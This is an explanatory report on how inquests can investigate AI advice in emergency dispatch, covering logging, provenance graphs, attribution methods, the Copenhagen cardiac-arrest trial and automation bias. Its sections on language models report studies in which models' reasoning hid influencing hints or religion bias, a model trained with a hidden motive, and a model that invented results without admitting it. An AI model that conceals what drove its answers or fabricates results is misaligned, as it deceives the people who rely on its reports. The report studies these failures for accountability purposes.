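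A first witness statement can take two and a half years, as it did in Manchester, so a service could reasonably decide that several years is the right period for keeping an emergency-call system's logs. If it keeps them only for the minimum period, someone must remember to preserve them after a death, but in the fictional call the service might not connect the death with the prompt for months.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act and set new dates, because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were running late. The duties now start as follows:

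| System | Start date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because it evaluates emergency calls or dispatches responders | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because of EU product-safety law, which can include medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in service before its start date, for use by public authorities | When its design changes significantly, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The last row applies to many control rooms. A public ambulance service that installs a tool in 2026 and leaves its design largely unchanged could go without the required logs until August 2030. The Act doesn't govern emergency services in Britain or the United States, but a supplier that also sells in the EU may find it simpler to build the same logging into every copy of its product.

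### Joining the records together

Even with good logging, an investigator may still have a disordered set of files, such as audio from the telephone system, a score from the supplier and a settings history from the IT department. A provenance graph can put them in order by showing provenance, the traceable history of a piece of information, as boxes joined by arrows. Each arrow runs from a result back to something that helped produce it, so the investigator can start at the referral to the nurse line and work backwards.

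In 2010, Naja, Moreau and Rogers at the University of Southampton applied this method to emergency decisions in *Provenance of Decisions in Emergency Response Environments*. They used RoboCup Rescue, a competition in which software agents respond to a simulated earthquake. Their ambulance agents followed a crude rule of going to the nearest trapped civilian, however badly hurt the others were. The researchers worked out how to record each step of an agent's decision, such as checking its position, sorting its list of civilians or planning a route, and the information used in that step.

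They designed the graph to answer four questions that would be familiar at an inquest. How did an ambulance rescue this person? Why did nobody rescue that one? Why did an ambulance change its target? Why did a rescue take so long? For the second question, the program searches the agents' sorted lists to find where the dead civilian is missing. This is useful because people often complain to reviewing bodies that help never came, and an ordinary log of actions is little help in explaining something that didn't happen.

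Naja and colleagues built their graphs in an early format called the Open Provenance Model. They also submitted their scenario to a group studying provenance at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. In 2013 the W3C published PROV, the successor to the Open Provenance Model. Luc Moreau of the Southampton team was one of PROV's editors.

PROV has three building blocks. An "entity" is a thing, such as a transcript or a score. An "activity" is a step that uses or produces entities. An "agent" is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for a step. The table sets out the fictional call in these terms.

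| Activity | Agent | Entities used | Entity produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing | Speech model 2.8 | Call audio | Transcript up to 02:14:09 |
| Scoring | Advice model 4.2 | Transcript | Score of 0.8137 |
| Displaying | Dispatch software | Score; threshold of 0.75 | Prompt at 02:14:10 |
| Deciding | Dispatcher | Caller's words; **prompt (link missing from the system log)** | Referral to the nurse line |

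The system log supports everything in the first three rows. For the last row, it shows that the dispatcher clicked "accept" 22 seconds after the prompt appeared, but not that the prompt influenced the decision. The dispatcher might already have chosen the nurse line, or might have clicked without reading to clear the screen. Without a click, the investigator would know even less, because a prompt that someone reads and rejects can leave the same trace as one that nobody notices.

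The Southampton agents didn't have this gap, because software made every decision and could record exactly what it had used. When a dispatcher decides, the link between the decision and the information used has to come from somewhere else, and in the good entry it comes from the dispatcher's own account. Making the software add the link automatically after every click would be a mistake, because it would present an assumption about the dispatcher's thinking as a recorded fact, and an investigator might believe it.

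The log also doesn't record the reasons for the score. A replay can confirm that version 4.2 gives this transcript a score of 0.8137, but it can't show what in the transcript mattered. The model may have relied on the vomiting, the lack of chest pain or a phrase common in the harmless calls in its training data. A coroner would particularly want to know whether the sweating, which can be a sign of a heart attack, affected the score.

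## Explaining why a model gave its output

An investigator who has restored advice model 4.2 can confirm its score and also test how much a symptom affected it, for example by deleting the words "he's sweating" from the transcript and running the model again. If the score rises from 0.81 to 0.82, the coroner learns that the sweating counted against the nurse line, but too little to make a practical difference.

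Courts already ask people for this sort of information. Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, reviewed what US law demands of people who have to explain a decision. They concluded that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

1. What were the main factors in the decision? In the fictional call, the coroner would want to know what pushed the score up to 0.81.
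2. Would changing a particular factor have changed the result? The man's wife might ask whether the prompt would still have appeared if he had had chest pain.
3. Why did two similar cases get different results, or two different cases the same one? Another man of 58 with stomach pain may have got an ambulance that week.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz argue that an investigator can answer these questions without following the model's internal arithmetic, just as a court doesn't trace signals through a witness's neurons. The investigator can change the input and observe the output, which also lets the supplier keep its trade secrets.

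They expect more trouble with factors that nobody thought of in advance. The transcript has no field for sweating, and callers may say "clammy" or "dripping wet", so the investigator must decide which words count as sweating. It may become clear which symptom matters only after the post-mortem. A coroner can ask a human witness a new question on the spot, but somebody has to design a new test for a model.

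### Sharing out the score

Feature attribution is used to identify the main factors behind a score. It gives each feature, meaning each piece of information in the input, a share of the score. Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide winnings among players who cooperate in a game. If the features of a call are added one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when that feature is added, over every possible order.

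Two features of the fictional call show how this works and where it goes wrong. Feature A is "speaks in full sentences", which suggests that the patient isn't short of breath. Feature B is "answered no to chest pain". Everything else in the transcript stays the same.

The investigator needs scores for versions of the call in which one or both features are missing, and so has to decide what "missing" means. Without A, the patient is too breathless to finish a sentence. Without B, there are two reasonable possibilities: the caller answered yes, or the dispatcher never asked. Suppose the model gives these scores:

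| Features present | Score if "missing B" means "yes" | Score if "missing B" means "not asked" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| A only | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| B only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both (the real call) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

With "yes" as the comparison, A adds 0.15 if it joins first (0.55 − 0.40) and 0.21 if it joins after B (0.81 − 0.60), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.18. B, the answer about chest pain, is the bigger factor because it adds 0.20 or 0.26, which averages 0.23. The two shares add up to 0.41, the gap between 0.40 and 0.81.

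If the comparison is "not asked" instead, A adds 0.20 or 0.21, an average of 0.205, and B adds 0.10 or 0.11, an average of 0.105. The man's speech now counts for almost twice as much as the answer about chest pain, although the model, the call and the score of 0.81 are the same.

Both calculations are correct. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats Shapley values as answers to the question "why this output rather than that one?", and here the investigator has changed the output used for comparison. At an inquest, the choice of comparison could favour one side. A supplier that wanted to stress what the caller had said would prefer "yes", while a family who suspected that the tool went by how well the man was speaking would prefer "not asked". The same paper points out that there may be no real case with the model's average output, which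 might otherwise seem a neutral comparison.

A real model has far more than two features. The general formula, as Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give it, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is feature i's share, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorial term is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. With two features, this proportion is always a half. With 20, there are more than a million sets to score, so software usually estimates φᵢ from a sample of them.

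### Why attribution methods disagree

The Shapley value became popular partly because of a proof that no other way of dividing up a score meets certain sensible conditions. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed that there are several ways to apply the Shapley value to a model, that they give very different results, and that the proof doesn't establish which one to use.

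Some versions even give a share to a feature that the model never uses. This can happen when the method fills in missing information from similar past cases. If sweating and chest pain often occur together in the records, knowing that a patient is sweating changes the method's estimate of whether the patient has chest pain. Sweating can then receive part of the credit for the score, even though the model has no access to it. A coroner who relied on that version could wrongly find that the tool had used the sweating.

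Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions on five datasets and found that none did best on every technical measure. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the choice of comparison heavily influences the result, and that there may be no neutral comparison.

Methods that don't use Shapley values add to the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that ran six attribution methods on four tasks. The median agreement between two methods' rankings of feature importance was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet every requirement on even a short list of reasonable ones, so better software won't remove the problem.

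They add that people can manipulate attributions to show almost any pattern of importance while hardly changing the model's predictions, so an inquest has good reason not to rely on the supplier's chart. An independent expert should do the calculation, state which comparison they used, and show the result for at least one other reasonable choice. If the same feature ranks first each time, the inquest can give the ranking some weight.

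### What would have changed the advice

A counterfactual is a statement of what the output would have been if some input had been different. The investigator can find several just by comparing each score in the table with the prompt's threshold of 0.75.

| Change to the call | Score | Does the prompt appear? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | Yes |
| The patient can't finish a sentence | 0.60 | No |
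| The caller answers yes to chest pain | 0.55 | No |
| The dispatcher doesn't ask about chest pain | 0.70 | No |

Any one of these changes would have prevented the prompt. It no longer matters which feature was "more important", because the prompt depended on both. The witness also can't make the statement without naming the comparison, so nobody can hide it in the software's settings.

The last row is awkward for the service because the dispatcher asked a sensible question, and the answer helped trigger advice that sent the call to the wrong place. With a threshold of 0.65, though, the prompt would have appeared even if nobody had asked.

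Counterfactuals can also explain why similar cases got different results. Suppose the other man of 58 scored 0.66 and got an ambulance. The investigator can copy details one at a time from his transcript into the transcript of the fatal call until the score drops below the threshold. If the score falls when "it came on suddenly" replaces "since supper", that phrase accounts for at least part of the difference. The order of the swaps can affect the result, so it is worth trying more than one order.

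A careless edit can produce a misleading result. If the investigator changes "no" to "yes" but leaves in a later remark that "his chest is fine", the model receives a contradictory transcript unlike the calls it was trained on. Even a careful edit shows only what the model would have done. If the caller had answered yes, the answer would have prompted further questions and changed the rest of the call.

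### Using a model that people can read

Attribution and counterfactual tests are useful because most models are too complicated to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should avoid such models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones, such as a short list of rules, that a person can follow from input to output.

Rudin objects mainly to simplified explanations of complicated models. If a simplified explanation matched the model in every case, nobody would need the complicated model, and if it doesn't, it is sometimes wrong and the reader can't tell when. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, make a similar but less hostile point, comparing simplified explanations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows the limits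 can use such an approximation safely, but lay people, including most jurors and bereaved families, may be misled if they take it for a description of the real model.

Suppose the service had used a readable model, such as a points card. Each call starts with 10 points and loses 4 for chest pain, 3 for breathlessness, 3 for sweating and 2 for age over 50. The software suggests the nurse line only if at least 7 points remain. I chose these numbers to illustrate the arithmetic and have no clinical basis for them. The man in the fictional call would have had 5 points, so the software would not have suggested the nurse line, and the coroner at the inquest could check that by hand.

 

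A readable model can still give bad advice. A card with no line for sweating would have left the man with 8 points and sent him to the nurse line. That advice would have been just as wrong, even though anyone could see how the card reached it. But the people who designed and bought the card could have noticed before anybody died that sweating was missing.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that comes in meaningful categories, such as age or number of previous offences. In her best-known example, a few short rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that some US courts use. The objection is stronger for sound, images and free text, where complicated models are clearly more accurate. Rudin accepts that these kinds of data are harder, but argues that researchers can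 make models for them more readable too.

A dispatch tool could combine the two approaches. A complicated model would turn the call into a list of answers, such as "sweating: yes", and a readable card would score them. The coroner could check the list against the recording and the score against the card.

The philosopher Alex John London, also writing in 2019, objected to giving priority to readable models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked. On this view, a service should choose the tool that performs best in proper tests, whether or not anyone can read it. That is reasonable for a well-tested tool, but Lee and colleagues' review showed that few dispatch tools have been well tested. Until that changes, a service that buys an unreadable model may have neither an explanation nor good evidence of performance to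 offer an inquest.

### A language model's own reasons

A user can simply ask a language model for its reasons, and many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The stated reasons and the chain of reasoning are both further outputs of the model, and either can be fluent but false.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats a model's explanation of its own decision as faithful if it mentions every factor that changed the decision and no others.

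In the standard experiment, researchers add something to the prompt that influences the model's answer, then check whether its written reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study described in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

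Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models.

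These figures are higher than Chen's, but that doesn't prove that models have become more honest. Young's hints were more explicit, and DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in the new study. The results also depend on how the reasoning is judged, as a different method gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same cases. Even at that higher rate, the reasoning left out the hint about one time in six.

A cruder keyword search found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A service that stores only the final answer may therefore lose the best clue to what influenced that answer. Some suppliers don't give customers the full reasoning, so access to it is another point to settle in the contract.

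Models' stated reasoning also leaves out influences that nobody planted as hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one detail. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. When the difference in religion reversed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair with identical finances, the reasoning treated the debt as a decisive problem for one applicant and as acceptable for the other.

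Three of the models also favoured loan applicants with better English, by between 2.1 and 4.8 points, usually without citing it as a reason. Although this result comes from loan applications, it suggests testing whether the fictional tool mistakes limited English for shortness of breath. A patient with little English may speak in fragments while breathing normally, which could mislead a model that relies on "speaks in full sentences".

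Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. They gave 18 models short profiles, including some of possible heart patients, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Five other models then predicted the original model's answer to a slightly different profile, with and without the explanation. The explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

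So the explanations contain real information, but between 5% and 15% of them were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car carry on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. An average gain in prediction is useful to a developer, but an inquest examines one output and cannot easily tell whether the explanation for it is misleading.

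A reviewing body should not give an explanation more weight because it sounds like a clinician's. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying changes that would reverse their own decisions, but that one style of prompt made the explanations look more like human reasoning while making them less faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for reasons can also alter the decision, so an investigator who adds "explain your answer" to the original prompt is no longer replaying the original event.

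### Reading the model's internal state

Researchers have tried to avoid relying on the model's own account by examining its activations, the lists of numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns these numbers into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow the second copy to rebuild the activation accurately.

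Anthropic tested the tool on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated auditor identified the motive in less than 3% of attempts without the tool and in 12% to 15% with it, so even with the tool it failed most of the time. The tool's descriptions can also include invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

The tool is less good at showing whether a particular factor changed the output, which is the question that matters most at an inquest. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system a transcript of a model's response and asked whether a specific edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They then let the system use Anthropic's tool or one of two others that read activations. None of the three improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both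 the relevant factor and the behaviour, but when the factor did affect the behaviour, they stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found something similar in November in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Their several improvements made the tool better at most tasks, but not at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

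The researchers had more encouraging results with invented facts. They gave a small model clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a necessary tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. Descriptions of its activations sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model had internally marked the material as false. The results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the tool that produces the descriptions. Still, an investigator who suspects that an item in an AI-written briefing was made up could use such a phrase as a lead.

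Few investigators will be able to use these tools, which need access to the model's internal numbers. A police force or ambulance service that rents a model over the internet doesn't have that access. Only the AI company could run the analysis, and it may have an interest in the result.

### Editing the prompt and running it again

The simplest method, changing part of the input and running the model again, gives the clearest evidence about causes. Karvonen and colleagues used it to establish the right answers for their experiment. In one case, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 out of 30 runs. The researchers suspected that two labels in the code, "max" and "min", were causing the error. When they renamed the labels "a" and "b", which left the code's behaviour unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 out of 30 runs.

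In another case, a model invented the name of a file it needed. Its instructions included a rule to reply with "NO other text", and when the researchers removed that rule, the model reported that the file was missing. If a control-room assistant made up an item in a commander's briefing for a similar reason, whoever wrote its hidden instructions could bear much of the responsibility.

An automated investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars, so expense is not a good reason to skip it. Having the original model and the complete prompt is harder. Because a language model's answers vary, the result is a rate. For example, an expert can tell an inquest that the error appeared in 26 of 30 runs with the original wording and 1 of 30 without it. Figures like those make it very probable, but not certain, that the wording caused the error on the night. If the counts were 16 and 13, the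 expert should say that the test was inconclusive.

### What an expert could tell an inquest

The right method depends on the claim that somebody wants to make.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What the expert should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| "The prompt would not have appeared if he had had chest pain" | A rerun of the same model with that answer changed | The exact edit, the model version and the threshold |
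| "The answer about chest pain mattered more than his speech" | Feature attribution | The comparison, and the ranking under other reasonable comparisons |
| "The tool deducted three points for sweating" | The scoring rules of a directly interpretable model | How the tool learned that he was sweating |
| "The assistant invented this item because of its instructions" | Many runs with and without the instruction | The number of runs and how often the error appeared |
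| "The model knew that the item was false" | None that is reliable yet; activation tools can suggest it | Who ran the tool, and whether other evidence agrees |
| "Religion played no part, because the reasoning doesn't mention it" | Paired tests on many cases; the stated reasoning is not enough | The number of cases and the smallest effect the test could detect |

The fictional inquest should rely mainly on the reruns. They would show that the prompt depended on both the man's speech and the answer about chest pain, and that his sweating hardly affected the score. If the supplier produced a chart ranking the factors, the coroner should first ask what comparison the chart was based on.

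Supporting a claim of bias requires evidence from far more than one call. Arcuschin and colleagues used 2,500 loan applications to detect an effect of 3.7 percentage points. A family who believed that the tool had treated a patient differently because of his accent or religion would need tests on a similar number of calls, and would probably depend on the ambulance service to supply those calls.

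## Finding out how far the advice shaped the decision

The coroner in the fictional case now knows why the software displayed its prompt, but not whether the dispatcher would have sent an ambulance without it. An expert can delete a phrase from the transcript and run the model again, but can't repeat the dispatcher's decision in the same way. The closest substitute is an experiment in Copenhagen, where researchers hid about half of an AI system's alerts at random and compared what dispatchers did with and without them.

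### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics. Fewer than one call in a hundred concerns a cardiac arrest, and a dispatcher who misses one doesn't tell the caller to start chest compressions (CPR). The problem is common elsewhere too. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to 25% of arrests go unrecognised in the initial call.

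In the Copenhagen system, a speech model turns the call into text, and a second model estimates from the text how likely a cardiac arrest is. It repeats the estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far. If the probability passes a set threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The alert doesn't include the probability or the words that raised it.

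Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the system on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. The servers were too small, so the model processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls. It flagged 5,847 of them, and the researchers randomised 5,242. Dispatchers saw the alert in one group, while in the other the software suppressed it but stored when it would have appeared. The researchers then removed the false alarms and some other calls, such as those where somebody had already started CPR, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

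| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to the model's alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Average time to the dispatcher's recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, and in the trial it was about 20 seconds faster. In 22 calls, the dispatcher didn't recognise the arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen.

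So people don't necessarily use the advice a system displays. But the alerts may still have had an effect. The trial covered only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help, so the improvement of 10 percentage points that the researchers had planned for was impossible. Based on a rough calculation from the counts in the table, the true effect could be anything from 2 points worse to 7 points better. The same dispatchers handled calls with the alert shown and calls with it hidden, so they may have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on the calls without them.

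Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the model's alerts, because only 17.8% were correct. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that obeying every alert in both groups would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more cardiac arrests and send 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. A service might well accept that many extra ambulance responses to save lives.

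The only other randomised trial that Lee and colleagues found, by Spangler and colleagues, tested a tool that rates patients' risk when ambulances are scarce. Dispatchers prioritised correctly 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it. The gain was modest, and this was the trial that the reviewers rated at high risk of bias.

### Would reasons have helped?

One possible cause is that the alerts come without reasons. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), a group that included two of the system's developers, make this argument in detail in *To explain or not to explain*. Their paper followed an independent assessment of the system by Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*. Every alert looks the same, whether the model's probability is barely over the threshold or close to certainty. A dispatcher who disagrees with an alert therefore has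 nothing to weigh against their own judgement and can't tell when to defer to it, yet they remain responsible whether they obey or ignore it. On this view, the tool doesn't really support the dispatcher's decision.

Amann and colleagues suggest highlighting the words that most influenced the alert. The dispatcher could then ask the caller to describe the noise if "snoring" was highlighted, or discount the alert if the highlighted word was plainly irrelevant.

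Other researchers, like Alex John London with his aspirin example, think proven accuracy is enough. Hildt's *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this the "Validation View", as opposed to the "Explanation View". Supporters of the Validation View can also point to evidence that explanations can fail or backfire. Amann and colleagues cite experiments in which a transparent model made users less likely to spot its errors, possibly because they had too much to read. Hildt describes a study in which image-based explanations did very little to protect clinicians from the mistakes of a systematically biased model.

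Copenhagen is an awkward case for the Validation View. The model was almost exactly as accurate on live calls as on old recordings, which is unusual, yet dispatchers made no significant use of it. It is also unclear whether dispatchers would use newer tools. In 2026 UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reported that the AI system ChatCPR beat human dispatchers in every head-to-head test on recordings of real 911 calls. Its developers want real-world trials, and Copenhagen shows why these are needed. But Amann and colleagues point out a circularity in relying on trials, since a tool without explanations has to be shown to work in one, and the trial will fail if the dispatchers don't already trust the tool.

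The case for explanations is also incomplete, because nobody has tested them in Copenhagen. Hildt notes that no study has investigated why the dispatchers paid so little attention to the alerts. Poor training is a plausible cause, and Blomberg and colleagues accept that they should have provided more training. The alerts were also rare, which made them easy to ignore. More than four in five were false, so the dispatchers' behaviour doesn't need a subtle explanation. Highlighted words would help only if they reflected what the model used, and different attribution methods often give conflicting results about that.

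For accountability, though, the argument for showing the system's reasons on the dispatcher's screen is stronger than Amann and colleagues make it. Dispatchers do have to account for the calls this report covers, although the paper is right that on most shifts they "usually won't need to explain their decisions" or their use of the system to anyone. A dispatcher who has seen a reason can say what they made of it, and an expert can later test whether it reflected how the system produced its advice.

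### Following advice too readily

Hildt observes that the Copenhagen dispatchers did the opposite of what theory predicted. They worked under time pressure with a system whose workings they couldn't see, and researchers expect automation bias in those conditions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or miss what it fails to flag, because of inadequate checking.

The classic experiments come from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and for another six it recommended something the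 instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 0.18. Researchers call these misses omission errors. Students with the aid made even more commission errors, in which they followed a wrong recommendation, averaging 3.92 out of a possible six. Only one student made none, and nearly a quarter followed the aid every time it was wrong.

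The aid still did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A reviewing body that looks only at the fatal call will see the harm but miss this overall benefit.

The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was 94%, yet they still followed it when it was wrong. A dispatcher who tells an inquest "I never really trusted that system" may be sincere and still have followed its advice.

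Wrong advice can mislead professionals too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Advice from language models has a similar effect, at least in a small trial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Doctors who received sound suggestions scored about 85%. Those who received deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%, even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Language models write fluent clinical prose,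 so a wrong suggestion may come with a persuasive argument. Neither study involved a live emergency call.

False alarms probably explain much of why people followed these systems so readily when the Copenhagen dispatchers didn't. The NASA aid was wrong about one time in 16, while the Copenhagen alerts were wrong more than four times in five. The kind of advice may matter as well. A cardiac arrest alert contradicts a dispatcher who thinks the call is routine, and it requires an immediate, resource-intensive response. The prompt in the fictional call steered the dispatcher towards less work, which they were already inclined to choose.

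The difficulty of the call also affects how much the advice shapes the decision. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) analysed how ambulance dispatchers used a system that automatically assigns vehicles to emergencies. Dispatchers relied on it for simple events but tended to choose vehicles themselves as events became more complex, even though services buy such systems largely to help with complex events.

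A reviewing body therefore can't assume that people follow machines or that they ignore them. It also shouldn't treat automation bias as purely a personal failing. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita look for its causes in the user, the technical design and the organisation. In the fictional case, the reviewers would examine the dispatcher, the screen that showed no reasons and the managers who lowered the threshold.

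### Does having to answer for it make people check?

If accountability made responders more careful with machine advice, the prospect of an inquest would help even before a death occurred. The evidence that accountability has this effect is encouraging for students but weaker for professionals.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used simulated flight tasks like those in the NASA report. Students who were told beforehand that they would have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who didn't expect to justify anything.

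Professional pilots were harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, gave airline pilots similar opportunities for error in a simulator and told some of them that they would be accountable, which made no significant difference. The pilots' own sense of accountability did matter, regardless of what the researchers had told them. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recalls that those who felt more accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots.

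That finding is a correlation, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Professionals may also feel accountable already, so a memo reminding dispatchers that they are answerable for their decisions probably won't achieve much. What the service measures could matter more. If a manager asks every week about call-handling times but never about wrongly accepted prompts, dispatchers learn that they are accountable for speed rather than for checking the prompts.

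### Why an honest witness can be wrong

Investigators should ask a dispatcher whether a prompt influenced them, but a sincere answer can still be false.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence on how people explain their choices. In one of their own studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, while believing that they are remembering.

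People will even defend a choice they didn't make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked volunteers to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for the choice, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

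Choosing between stockings or photographs matters far less than a decision on a 999 call, and people may understand their own reasons better when more is at stake. The evidence from pilots is closer to emergency work. Mosier describes simulated flights in which an automated warning wrongly indicated an engine fire. Pilots shut the engine down and justified doing so by recalling several other signs of fire that had never appeared. She calls this "phantom memory". At an inquest, such a pilot would honestly describe a careful cross-check that never happened, and their account would almost completely hide the warning's influence.

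Testimony is still useful. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report accurately on what was in their attention, particularly if someone asks soon afterwards. They are much less reliable on why one thing led to another. An investigator should therefore start with what the dispatcher saw, heard and was about to do, and leave "why" until later. In the good log entry for the fictional call, "was about to send an ambulance at routine priority" is fairly strong evidence. "I accepted because it fitted what I already thought" is weaker, although the dispatcher wrote both in the same minute. The defence that a lawyer might prefer, "I would have done the same without the prompt", is also weaker.

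### Knowing how it ended

The dispatcher wrote that entry at 02:19, before anyone knew the man would die. A statement taken after his death could be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known.

Hindsight changes people's memories of their own opinions. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results were, and afterwards asked them to recall their answers. *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975) reports that the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had taken place. A dispatcher who learns of the death may similarly come to remember being uneasy about the sweating. That memory would make the prompt look more influential than it was, because the prompt would seem to have overcome a doubt the dispatcher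 never had.

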